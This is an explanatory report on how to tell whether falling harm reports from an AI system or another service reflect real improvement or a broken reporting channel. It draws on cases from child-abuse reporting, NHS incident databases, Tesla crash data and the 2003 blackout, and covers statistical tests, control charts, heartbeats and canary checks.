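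Supporters of scanning still wanted a specific legal basis, and the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, pushed to bring the exemption back. In July 2026, EU countries adopted a new temporary regime that lasts until 2028 and does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

The two sides also disagree about how useful the reports are. According to Meister, only slightly more than half of the reports NCMEC sends to the BKA are relevant under criminal law. If platforms filtered out the rest, the number of reports would fall by almost half, but the police would lose no criminal cases.

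### Child abuse hotlines when schools closed

When schools closed in the spring of 2020, many of the adults who usually report child abuse stopped seeing children. School staff normally make about a fifth of the reports to US child protection agencies. In their 2020 paper *Suffering in Silence*, the economists Baron, Goldstein and Wallace used data from earlier years to estimate how many allegations Florida would have received in March and April 2020. The actual number was about 15,000 (27%) lower. They attribute most of the shortfall to the school closures.

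Abuse itself could also have changed. Lockdown stressed families and kept children at home with the adults who might hurt them, but it also meant that a second adult was home more often. Hospital data offer a partial check because hospital cases don't depend on a teacher noticing something. Swedo and colleagues, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that emergency visits related to child abuse and neglect also fell in 2020. But the number that ended in a hospital admission held steady, so the share admitted rose from 2.1% to 3.2%. This suggests that serious cases continued while families with milder ones stayed away.

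Maassel and colleagues, however, found that US children's hospitals admitted fewer children with head injuries from abuse in 2020 than in the years before. Families can't easily leave such injuries untreated, so some of the most severe abuse may really have declined. The loss of reporters probably explains most of the 27% drop, but the hospital studies disagree too much to rule out a real fall as well.

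A company can lose reporters in the same way. If the bank closed half its branches, branch staff there would no longer hear customers mention a fee the assistant got wrong. Some of those customers would complain through the app, and others would not bother.

### A new incident database in England

A count can also fall because people have started sending reports elsewhere. Between 2021 and 2024 the English health service replaced its national incident database, the National Reporting and Learning System, with Learn from Patient Safety Events. Hospitals switched at different times. As each one left, the old database received fewer reports, even if the hospital's staff reported as much as before.

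Adding the totals from the old and new systems corrects for the move between them, but the combined figures still aren't comparable over time. Staff answer different questions in the new system, which records psychological harm separately from physical harm. They also have to learn a new form, which can temporarily change how much they report. NHS England paused its yearly figures for individual hospital organisations during the change. This prevented misleading comparisons, but it also left readers without public figures that could show a real change in safety.

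### Tesla's late crash reports

The US road-safety regulator's Standing General Order, introduced in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system or a driver-assistance system is on, or within 30 seconds of its use. Automated driving systems drive without a human's constant attention, while driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, require the driver to keep watching the road. By August 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,308 of the more than 2,600 reported driver-assistance crashes, partly because it makes the most cars with such systems, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. A reporting fault at Tesla alone can therefore distort the national count.

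In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry because many of Tesla's reports concerned crashes that had happened at least several months earlier. Tesla had to report most of those crashes within one or five days of learning about them. It had submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. NHTSA listed 123 reports, about 5% of Tesla's total. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

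Until those reports arrived, the public count was too low, and readers could have taken it as a sign of safer driving. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, describes one crash that Tesla reported in June 2024, seven months after it happened.

NHTSA's questions to Tesla indicate where it suspects reports were lost. In September 2025, NHTSA asked about outages in Tesla's databases, interruptions in the data sent by cars, and faulty communication modules in the cars. It also asked about crashes that customers had described to Tesla but that Tesla may never have reported. In a revised request in October, NHTSA wrote that it understood that some data sources had not been identifying reportable crashes as intended, and that Tesla had begun to search the older data. NHTSA asked how Tesla finds out when its reporting tools fail, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four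 people and that a newspaper had covered.

Tesla had to state in each late report how it learned of the crash. The sources it listed include a data privacy request, an employee who mentioned the crash, and the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. This suggests that Tesla learned of some crashes through routes other than the automatic system.

The automatic system may also miss the worst crashes. US Senator Markey's office warned in a 2026 letter that a car sends Tesla no data if a crash is severe enough to destroy its communication equipment. NHTSA's September question about faulty modules explicitly excluded damage from the crash itself, so the answer will not settle this concern.

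NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding from the inquiry yet. In November 2025 Tesla (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers confidential permanently. In January 2026 Tesla complained that answering several inquiries at once was "unduly burdensome", according to Electrek (2026). The public evidence fits a broken channel rather than a suppressed one, but the explanation comes mainly from Tesla. In a separate inquiry into crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA concluded in March 2026 that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to underreporting for part of the period.

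### The 2025 change to the crash reporting order

NHTSA revised the order in April 2025, adding a new property-damage threshold for reporting (Carrier Management, 2025). A company that no longer has to report a minor crash will usually not send any details of it, so an analyst can't add those crashes back to the count. NCMEC could undo bundling because a bundled report keeps the details of each incident. To compare crashes before and after the revision, the analyst can only apply the new threshold to the old reports, if they describe the damage well enough, and use the smaller totals.

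Tesla's driver-assistance reports have not fallen since the change. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) counts nearly 4,000 of them and finds that the number rises every year. These reports are a poor test of the new threshold, which applies to automated driving systems. The increase also doesn't show that Tesla's systems have become more dangerous, since drivers may be using them for more miles. Lambert believes Tesla's drivers already cover more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's.

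Late reports can also distort these comparisons. If an analyst counts crashes by the date of the report, a batch of late reports inflates one month's count and makes the next month look safer. Lambert's chart avoids this problem by using the month of the crash, but the most recent months may look safer than they were until all their reports arrive.

### Complaints about Tesla's unexpected braking

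NHTSA seems to have accepted one large fall in reports as real. In late 2021 it began receiving more complaints from owners of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed suddenly on open roads while cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance system was on. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, until the driver pressed the accelerator. NHTSA opened an inquiry in February 2022 and announced its closure on 2 July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

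In its closing document, NHTSA counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla. It notes that Tesla released software updates targeting the problem in February and March 2022, and that reports then fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. This decline could be read as evidence that the updates worked.

The agency's earlier figures make this less certain. In a letter to Tesla on 4 May 2022, NHTSA counted 758 complaints, while the closing document gives 314 for 16 February. The table shows how many complaints arrived in each period, based on these running totals and the assumption that the yearly figures also count complaints to NHTSA.

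| Period | New complaints | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 16 February 2022 | 215 | About 140 |
| 17 February to 4 May 2022 | 444 | About 175 |
| 5 May 2022 to end of 2023 | 357 | About 18 |
| 2024 | 45 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 19 | About 2 |
| January to June 2026 | 3 | 0.5 |

Complaints did not slow in the weeks around and after the updates. With the 354 complaints that NHTSA reports in its opening document, instead of 314, the first two rates would be almost equal, at about 160 a month. The updates may still have worked, since owners could have been writing about earlier incidents, and some may not have installed the new software yet. NHTSA also acknowledges that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage.

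If publicity had raised the share of incidents that owners reported in early 2022, that share would have dropped again once the news faded, with or without a repair. Some owners probably also got used to the braking, or stopped using cruise control and so experienced it less often. Others had already complained and saw no reason to do so again.

Still, if the braking had continued at its early 2022 rate, owners would have to have become about 100 times less likely to complain by 2025, or have almost stopped using the system. Fading publicity and habit could explain much of the decline in complaints but probably not all of it, especially as Tesla had released updates aimed at this fault. The problem probably did improve, but we can't tell how much from the complaints.

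In July 2024, NHTSA requested data that could have provided better evidence on this question. It asked for each car's latest mileage, which would allow it to calculate complaints per mile, and for the same data on 2023 and 2024 models, whose owners had not had years to get used to the problem. It also requested measurements from 148 clips that Tesla had determined showed false slowdowns. A similar review of clips recorded with the newer software could have shown, independently of owners' reports, whether the cars still braked without cause.

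The closing document contains no rate per mile, no comparison with newer cars and no results from the clips. Tesla received about 22 times as many complaints as NHTSA did, but the document doesn't break down Tesla's complaints by year. A similar fall in those complaints would have strengthened the case for a real improvement, although publicity could have affected both channels.

NHTSA based its decision less on the fall in reports than on how little harm it found. It identified no collisions, and the cars stayed in their lanes. It closed the inquiry citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that this did not rule out a safety defect. So closing the inquiry could have been reasonable even if the updates had only partly worked.

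## Can the reports themselves show that the channel is broken?

Facts from outside the counts, such as the date Meta began encrypting its chats, explained most of those falls. A deployer often has little more than its own log to start from. It cannot tell from the monthly total alone whether harm fell or a smaller share of it was reported, but details such as who reported, when, and how serious the harm was can sometimes narrow down the cause.

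### Why totals cannot separate harm from capture

Suppose that harmful answers occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. The number in a month then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. If the average is μ, the probability of exactly n incidents is e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!. Suppose also that each incident has the same probability p of reaching the log, whatever happens to the others. To find the probability of exactly r reports, we add up the ways of getting r reports from every possible number of incidents:

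P(r reports) = Σₙ [e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!] × [n! / (r! (n − r)!)] pʳ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ = e^(−μp) (μp)ʳ / r!

The number of reports also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean μp. The two unknowns appear only as a product, so we can estimate that product from the report totals, but not either unknown separately. The invented bank would average 60 reports with either a safer assistant or a weaker channel, and each possible total has exactly the same probability in both cases. More months of data would only make the estimate of the product more precise.

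Some statisticians have tried to get around this by using how counts change over time. In one model, each period's count consists of new cases plus some left over from the previous period, as with an infection that lasts for weeks. This makes successive counts correlated, and if only 60% of cases are reported, each correlation shrinks to 60% of its true value. Suppose the reports have a correlation of 0.30 with the previous period and 0.15 with the one before that. The correlation halves from one step to the next, which in this model means the true values are 0.50 and 0.25. Since 0.30 is 60% of 0.50, the share of cases reported must be 60%.

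But a different hidden process could produce correlations of 0.30 and 0.15 even if every case were reported. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) raises this problem and concludes that such estimates depend on choosing the right model of how the hidden counts are related over time. For disease surveillance, *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) concludes that estimating the reporting probability from a time series alone is generally not feasible, because models with different reporting probabilities can fit the data almost equally well.

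According to *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021), an analyst can separate the harm rate from the reporting rate in a common model if some measured factor affects reporting but not harm. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (2026) proves this for a simple case in which the harm rate is constant, the detection probability follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and the factor takes at least four different values.

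In practice, this works poorly when the capture rate is low. Suppose the bank moved its complaint form one menu deeper each month for three months, and each move cut the odds of a report by 39%. With 2,000 harmful answers a month and a capture rate that starts at 5%, the bank would log about 100, 62, 38 and 23 reports. With 4,000 harmful answers a month and a rate that starts at 2.5%, it would log about 100, 61, 37 and 23. The two series differ slightly, so the proof holds, but random variation would hide a difference of one report.

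### Is the fall larger than chance?

The totals can still show whether the bank's fall from 100 to 60 is likely to be random. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum:

(100 − 60) / √(100 + 60) = 40 / 12.6 ≈ 3.2

If nothing had changed, a difference of at least 3.2 standard errors in either direction would occur about once in 600 comparisons. Something probably changed, but the test gives the same result for a safer assistant and a broken form. The same 40% drop is weaker evidence of a change when the counts are small. If one category of complaint fell from 10 to 6, the difference would be only one standard error, which is common by chance.

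The test assumes that reports arrive independently, but complaints about an AI system often don't. If the assistant gives 300 customers the same wrong overdraft fee and the log captures 5% of these answers, that one fault adds about 15 reports. Two or three fewer faults of this size could account for most or all of the bank's fall in reports, without any lasting improvement. If such clusters made the variance three times the mean, the fall would be only 1.8 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large about once in 15 comparisons.

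A control chart extends the test to a whole series by showing each month's rate alongside the range expected from ordinary variation. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives the limits for a "u chart", which adjusts for exposure, as λ ± 3√(λ/k), where λ is the average number of reports per unit of exposure and k is the number of units that month. Suppose the bank measures exposure in millions of conversations and averaged 100 reports per million over the past year. The table shows the chart with three possible versions of the second month.

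| Month | Conversations | Reports | Reports per million | Expected range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months earlier | 800,000 | 85 | 106 | 66–134 | Inside |
| One month earlier | 900,000 | 84 | 93 | 68–132 | Inside |
| First month | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 70–130 | Inside |
| Second month | 1,000,000 | 60 | 60 | 70–130 | Below |
| Second month, if use had fallen | 600,000 | 60 | 100 | 61–139 | Inside |
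| Second month, if use had grown | 1,500,000 | 100 | 67 | 75–125 | Below |

The last row has the same number of reports as the first month, so a manager who looked only at that number would see nothing unusual. The chart shows that use grew faster than reports.

These limits become too narrow when exposure is very large. At 100 million conversations a month, the expected range would be 97 to 103 reports per million, and small changes in customers' habits would push many months outside it. ELFT (2026), an English health service trust, recommends using a "U′ chart" in this case, with limits based partly on how much the rate has varied from month to month. If the bank's rate usually varied 1.5 times as much as the Poisson model predicts, the range for a million conversations would widen to 55–145, and 60 would no longer fall outside it.

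A control chart can also miss a slow decline. If the capture rate fell by 3% of its value each month, the expected number of reports would not drop below 70 until the twelfth month. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the monthly shortfalls, and here the total would exceed three standard errors in the eighth month. Both calculations keep the old average as the baseline. If the bank recalculated the average every month from recent data, the baseline would fall with the reports.

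### When silence is suspicious

A reporting channel can also fail completely. The probability of receiving no reports in a period is e^(−m), where m is the number normally expected in that period. At 100 reports a month, the bank expects 10 in three days, so the chance of receiving none in any given three days is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. A gap that long would occur by chance about once every 18 years.

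If a category averages two reports a month, the probability of a month with no reports is e^(−2), or 13.5%. The chance of at least one empty month in a year is about 83%, so if every empty month raised an alarm, most alarms would be false. It is better to wait until the silence would be rare enough to justify an investigation. The probability of receiving no reports is 1 in 1,000 when about 6.9 are expected, which gives the waiting times in this table.

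| Series | Average per month | Silence with a 1-in-1,000 probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's whole log | 100 | 2 days |
| Complaints from the phone app | 40 | 5 days |
| One product | 10 | 3 weeks |
| One rare category | 2 | 3½ months |

Splitting the log by source lets the bank find faults that stop reports from some sources but not others. For example, five days without an app complaint would be a strong warning that the app's complaint form is broken. The split doesn't help much with rare categories, which may include the most serious harms.

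The calculation also needs a realistic expected rate. If customers file only a fifth as many complaints as usual over a three-day holiday weekend, the bank should expect two reports, and the chance of receiving none is 13.5% instead of 1 in 22,000.

### Signs in the detail of the reports

Different causes can remove different kinds of reports even if they leave the same total. Suppose 40 of the bank's 100 reports normally come from the app and 60 from the website, and that 40% of the reports from each source concern losses under €20. The table shows how this mix would change under three explanations for the second month.

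| | App | Website | Losses under €20 | Larger losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Safer assistant | 24 | 36 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Broken app form | 0 | 60 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| New €20 reporting threshold | 24 | 36 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A change in the mix of report types can reveal a local fault or a new rule, but an unchanged mix doesn't show that the channel works. If the channel weakened equally for every kind of report, the numbers would be the same as if the assistant had become safer.

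**A sudden drop on a release date.** If reports drop on the day the bank releases new software, the release may have broken the form or its connection to the log. But it may also have corrected the assistant's fee table. The bank can compare reports from the app and the website, since a better assistant should reduce complaints from both. If it releases the update to some customers first, it can also compare their reports with those from customers who still have the old version.

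**Minor reports vanish while serious ones hold steady.** This suggests that the reporting threshold has risen, or that the form is so tedious that customers use it only for large losses. A real repair could also produce this pattern. If the assistant stops misquoting a €3 cash machine fee, many small complaints should disappear. Serious reports are often too few to show whether they held steady, since a fall from five to three is well within ordinary variation.

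**The fall comes from one source or language.** If complaints in Polish stop while Polish-speaking customers use the assistant as much as before, the translated form may be faulty, or a reviewer who reads Polish may have left. Most of the corrected fall in CyberTipline reports in 2024 likewise came from a single platform, Facebook. But the channel may be working, and these customers may now complain another way, perhaps by phone. Chance is also a likely cause when a bank watches many small groups. Among 20 languages that average two reports a month each, nearly three will have no reports in a typical month.

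**Reports take longer to arrive.** A longer gap between a harmful answer and its report suggests people find the form harder to use or a backlog has built up. It may also mean the kind of harm has changed. A customer may notice a wrong transfer fee within a day but not notice a wrong mortgage charge until the yearly statement arrives.

Longer reporting delays alone can also make the count fall. Suppose the bank counts reports by the date of the harmful answer, reads the total on the last day of the month, and will eventually receive 120 reports about that month. If delays follow an exponential distribution, about 100 reports will have arrived by then if the average delay is 5 days, but only about 68 if it is 15 days. The bank can avoid this error by waiting the same length of time after each month ends, for example 60 days, before counting that month's reports.

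**Fewer near misses per harmful event.** Staff can easily skip reporting a near miss, since nobody was hurt and nobody is asking for compensation. If reports of near misses fall much faster than reports of harmful events, staff may have become less willing to report. But the same pattern could appear if the bank fixed the obvious errors that customers used to catch in time, but not the subtle ones that cause losses.

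The ratio also depends on who reports. Of the 5.9 million English hospital reports that Howell and colleagues analysed, 70.3% described no harm. Reports from pharmacies were especially likely to describe no harm, while doctors were more likely than other staff to report deaths. If a hospital's pharmacists moved to a separate reporting system, its ratio of near misses to harmful events could therefore fall without any change in safety or openness.

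### What repeat reports can reveal

When several people can report the same problem, their repeat reports contain information that the total number of reports does not. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeat reports to estimate how quickly city residents report problems such as dangerous trees. The method does not require knowing how many problems existed.

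The first report shows that a problem exists. The method then counts further reports until the city inspects or repairs the problem, or until a fixed limit such as 100 days. In its simplest form, the estimated reporting rate is:

reporting rate = total number of repeat reports / total time observed after the first reports

For example, if 100 fallen trees receive 50 repeat reports over a combined 500 days, the rate is 0.1 reports per tree per day. If reports arrive at a constant rate, the average wait for a first report is 1/0.1, or 10 days. An analyst who knows how long problems last can also calculate the share that get reported. If each tree would lie there for 20 days, it would receive two reports on average, and e^(−2), or 13.5%, of the trees would never be reported.

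The observation period must not depend on the reports in a way that determines the result. If an analyst always stopped counting just before the second report, there would be no repeats however willing people were to report. Liu and colleagues prove that the period can still end with an inspection that earlier reports prompted, which matters because the city sends inspectors sooner to problems that attract more reports.

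They applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York street trees from June 2017 to June 2020, and to 949,352 requests about streets and water in Chicago. After cleaning, the New York data covered 81,638 incidents. The estimated average wait for a first report about a hazardous tree was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, the estimated average was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Some New York neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as others, and neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates tended to report faster.

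Neighbourhoods with higher estimated reporting rates had slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree, so an official who took a high count to mean that residents report readily would have tended to rank neighbourhoods wrongly.

Liu and colleagues checked the estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. They knew roughly when the storm had damaged the trees, so they could measure the actual delays. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing groups than at estimating how long a particular problem went unreported.

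The method assumes that people report the same problem independently and at a constant rate. Liu and colleagues removed repeat reports by the same caller where they could. Their main model also allows for incidents that can receive only one report, perhaps because an official has marked a tree as already reported. About 66% of incidents fall into this group in the model, so the estimated rates depend on repeat reports about the remaining third. A version of the model without this group gave similar results.

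Liu and colleagues warn that the method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. Most harmful AI answers are also private, because only the customer who received the answer can report it. But if the same fault makes the assistant tell hundreds of customers the wrong overdraft fee, each of them can report it. The bank could then treat the fault as the problem and each complaint as a report about it.

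To do this, the bank would have to link complaints to faults, keep the duplicates, and record when it repaired each fault. After the first complaint about a fault, it should count affected conversations rather than days, because a fault in a popular feature reaches more customers each day. If known faults drew 100 further complaints from 2,000 affected conversations in one period and 60 from 2,000 in the next, the capture rate for such faults probably fell. The comparison would be misleading if customers copied complaints from social media, or if the bank announced the fault and people saw no need to report it. It would also miss any fault whose victims cannot reach the form, because the bank would never receive a first complaint.

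### England's flag for hospitals that report too little

A regulator can compare many organisations and look for those with suspiciously few reports. In 2013, England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, introduced a monitoring system that included an indicator called "potential under-reporting of patient safety incidents". CQC's *Intelligent Monitoring Report* (2013) on West Hertfordshire Hospitals gives an observed value of 226.85 for this indicator and an expected value of 235.27, which CQC classed as "no evidence of risk". The same report lists elevated risks for mortality and whistleblowing alerts, so staff at a hospital with a normal number of reports can still be raising concerns another way.

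In later guidance for mental health trusts, the public bodies that run mental health services, CQC (2020) treated a low number of incident reports per patient as the risk. It rated a trust "worse" if its z-score, the distance from the expected value in standard deviations, was between 2 and 3, and "much worse" if it was 3 or more. CQC also checked how many months out of the past six each trust had sent data to the national database. It rated a trust "worse" if it had sent data in only three or four of those months, and "much worse" if it had done so in two or fewer.

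In June 2014 the government turned such indicators into a public rating. According to its press release *NHS rated on open and honest reporting culture*, the rating combined the share of reports that involved harm, the regularity of reporting, a staff survey question about fairness, and two measures of possible underreporting. About one in five hospital trusts were rated "poor". ITV News' *20% of NHS trusts may be 'covering up' mistakes* (2014) presented this as a possible cover-up, although a health department spokeswoman said that a poor rating did not mean a trust was deliberately covering up mistakes.

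Such indicators are hard to interpret. For example, the 2014 rating treated a high share of reports involving harm as a sign of less openness, because staff who report only serious events produce such a share. CQC's 2020 guidance treated a high share as a possible sign of unsafe care. Either interpretation could be right for a particular hospital.

A comparison with other hospitals can't detect underreporting that they all share. If every hospital captured 14% of harm, as the US hospitals in the 2012 review did, none would stand out. It can also miss a hospital that has more harm than others but reports a smaller share of it. According to HSJ's *Revealed*, a CQC report found that staff at trusts rated "inadequate" were more likely to witness harmful errors but less likely to report them. A hospital with twice the usual harm and half the usual capture rate would have a normal number of reports.

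Little direct evidence shows how well the indicator worked. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared CQC's overall risk scores with the results of 103 later inspections and found that the scores did not predict the ratings. When trusts were divided into high and low risk, the scores correctly separated good from poor performers in 47.6% of cases, and only 6 of the 13 trusts rated "inadequate" had been in the highest risk band. But each score combined about 150 indicators, so the result doesn't show whether the underreporting indicator was useful by itself.

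King's College London, where Griffiths and colleagues worked, says its research led CQC to redesign its monitoring system. The underreporting indicator was still in the 2020 guidance for mental health trusts, but it depended on the old national incident database, which England finished replacing in June 2024. According to a review published by CQC (2024) that October, the regulator was still working with NHS England to redevelop its patient safety indicators for the new system.

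## How do heartbeat and canary checks show that a channel still works?

A deployer can find many technical faults in a reporting channel within minutes or hours by sending its own signals and test items. Statistical signs of a broken channel depend on the reports that arrive, and they can take weeks to appear. A *heartbeat* is a signal that a system sends at fixed intervals, and a missed signal raises an alarm. A *canary check* sends a harmless, labelled test item through the whole channel to see whether it arrives.

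### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power cut spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost electricity. Nearly two hours earlier, the alarm software had stopped working at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble began. Its control room operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally. The table gives the sequence of events from *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

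| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives. The alarm software then stalls, and new data overflow its input buffers. |
| 14:27 | A major power line shuts off and reconnects. No alarm sounds. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about the line. The FirstEnergy operator dismisses the information. |
| 14:41 | The server that runs the alarm software fails. A backup server takes over the stalled program. |
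| 14:54 | The backup server fails too. |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and stays off. |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server. Its diagnostics list every program as running, but the alarms are still frozen. |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The other two lines touch trees and stay off. |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are not working. |
| 16:06 | The loss of another line sets off the wider blackout. |

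The IT staff did not learn of the alarm failure until 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. They had received automatic pages about the failed servers but did not warn the control room, and after the restart they did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm software. Most of the system kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring organisations, so a check that data were arriving could have found nothing wrong. A heartbeat would have had to pass through the alarm software to reveal the failure. If 15 minutes without a heartbeat had triggered a separate alarm, the operators could have known by about 14:30, half an hour before the first of the three lines failed.

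The alarm failure did not cause the lines to touch trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. Running the alarm software for years without any check on it fits that description of decisions and inaction.

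### How a heartbeat works

Many installations of Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, include a heartbeat called Watchdog. Prometheus normally compares measurements with a list of rules and raises an alert when a rule's condition is true, for example when a disk is almost full. Another program, Alertmanager, forwards the alert to the people on duty. The condition in the Watchdog rule, which PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* reproduces, is "vector(1)". This is always true, so the alert never stops. It works as a heartbeat in four steps:

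1. Prometheus evaluates the rule and passes the alert to Alertmanager.
2. Alertmanager sends the alert to an outside service, about once a minute in the set-up described in Ironflow's *Alerts & Monitoring Scenarios*.
3. The outside service restarts a timer each time the alert arrives.
4. If the timer runs out, the outside service emails or texts someone.

A fault at any of these steps stops the signal, so staff do not have to predict what will go wrong. The runbook for Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* alert lists wrong settings, bad credentials and firewalls among the typical causes of a lost signal. A gap in the alert's history can also reveal a past outage. Red Hat's tests of its OpenShift platform require the Watchdog alert to have no gaps.

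The heartbeat is of little use without the outside timer. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* explains that the company's product sends the Watchdog alert to a "null receiver", which discards it to prevent unnecessary noise. Unless a customer changes this setting, nobody receives a message when the alert stops.

Even with a timer, a heartbeat tests only the parts it passes through. Prometheus can evaluate the Watchdog rule correctly while another rule fails. GitLab's *Prometheus failing rule evaluations* includes a 2018 log in which Prometheus could not evaluate a rule about delays in copying a database. The alert for that rule could not have fired however long the delay became, while the Watchdog alert could have kept firing.

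### Missing data, zeros and old data

A missing-data alarm goes off when real records stop arriving. It needs a separate limit for each type of record, as a March 2025 failure in Microsoft's Application Insights illustrates. This service collects measurements from customers' software. According to a Microsoft review that the software company Graphisoft (2025) posted on its status page, an update caused parts of the service to stop forwarding one type of data, called custom metrics, and Microsoft had no alarm for a drop in a single data type. The fault lasted about 24 hours undetected in one US region, so the rollout continued to western Europe, where the fault lasted several days. Microsoft found out when customers reported missing data.

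The invented bank could easily make the same mistake. It records 1,000,000 conversations a month but only about 111 complaints, so an alarm based on the total number of records would not go off if every complaint disappeared.

The bank also has to distinguish a recorded zero from a missing record. Suppose its output classifier, the program that screens the assistant's answers, logs only the answers it flags. A day without flags looks the same whether the classifier checked 33,000 conversations and found nothing or did not run at all. If it also logs a daily summary such as "33,000 checked, 0 flagged", a missing summary reveals the fault. The bank's charts should show a missing day as a gap, because a zero would look like a day without harm.

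The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) draws on Anthropic's own risk report to describe an 11-month gap of this kind at the company, which develops the Claude models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

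Anthropic later used a model to search every message that people sent during this period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or safety tests. Staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. There may have been little harm to record, but the lack of flags during those 11 months was not evidence of that.

Another useful alarm goes off when the newest item is older than a set limit. The bank's assistant starts about 23 conversations a minute on average, so during the day five minutes without a new one in the event log almost certainly means a fault. If use drops to a fiftieth of the average at four in the morning, a given five-minute period has about a 10% chance of having no new conversations, so the bank would need a longer limit at night.

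A check for stale data has to measure the age of the data themselves, not of the screen or file that displays them. In FirstEnergy's control room, the paper charts kept scrolling after the servers failed, and the pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed.

An age limit can also catch human error. On the day of the blackout, an analyst at MISO, which coordinated the region's grid, turned off the automatic schedule for a program that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes. After fixing a problem with the program, the analyst forgot to turn the schedule back on and went to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, when the last good estimate was 100 minutes old. An alarm for any estimate older than 15 minutes would have alerted them much sooner.

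### Matching counts

A heartbeat continues when a fault loses only part of the data, because recent items still arrive. In September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's monitoring software disrupted some of the programs that upload logs. This left customers with incomplete security logs for several services, including sign-in records (Help Net Security, *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*, 2024). Microsoft detected the problem within three days but needed another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround, and it could not recover some of the data.

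The bank can find partial losses by comparing how many items one part of the channel sends with how many the next part receives. In its first month, customers submitted 111 complaints and the team that keeps the log received 105. If the app and website number each complaint when the customer presses "send", the bank can identify the six missing ones. It should compare the complaint numbers as well as the totals, because six lost complaints and six duplicates would leave the totals equal. It should also keep the original of each complaint until the match succeeds, so that it can resend any that are lost.

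The same method works for reviewers' decisions. Of the 105 complaints that arrived, reviewers accepted 100 and rejected 5, so none are missing. If the accepted, rejected and waiting complaints added up to fewer than 105, some would have disappeared inside the ticket system, the software that holds complaints until a reviewer deals with them.

The bank can check the output classifier by comparing the number of conversations with the number of classifier results. A similar comparison for each of Anthropic's platforms could have exposed the missing classifier results within a day. This check works only if the classifier records a result for every conversation. If it records only flags, the expected number is unknown.

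Comparing the two counts tests only the path between the two counting points. If the "send" button in the bank's app does nothing, the app and the ticket system both record zero complaints, so the counts match.

### The canary check

A canary check can find a broken report button because it starts at the same point as the customer. The name refers to the birds that miners once carried to detect poisonous gas. Other computing terms also use the word "canary", but they don't refer to testing whether a report can get through. A "canary release" gives new software to a small share of users before everyone else, a "canary token" is a decoy file or password that raises an alarm when an intruder uses it, and a "canary string" is unique text in an AI benchmark that helps researchers detect whether a model was trained on the benchmark.

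For the bank, a canary check could work as follows:

1. A program opens the current version of the phone app, logs in as a test customer and asks the assistant about a fee.
2. It presses the feedback button and fills in the ordinary complaint form, including a test label and a unique number.
3. It records the time and presses "send".
4. A separate program looks for that number in the reviewers' queue.
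5. If the complaint has not arrived within two hours, the separate program alerts the staff.
6. If it has arrived, a reviewer closes it as a test, and the incident count leaves it out.

The count must exclude test complaints (canaries). One canary a day adds about 30 entries a month, so if real reports fell from 100 to 70 a month, a log that included the canaries would still contain about 100 entries.

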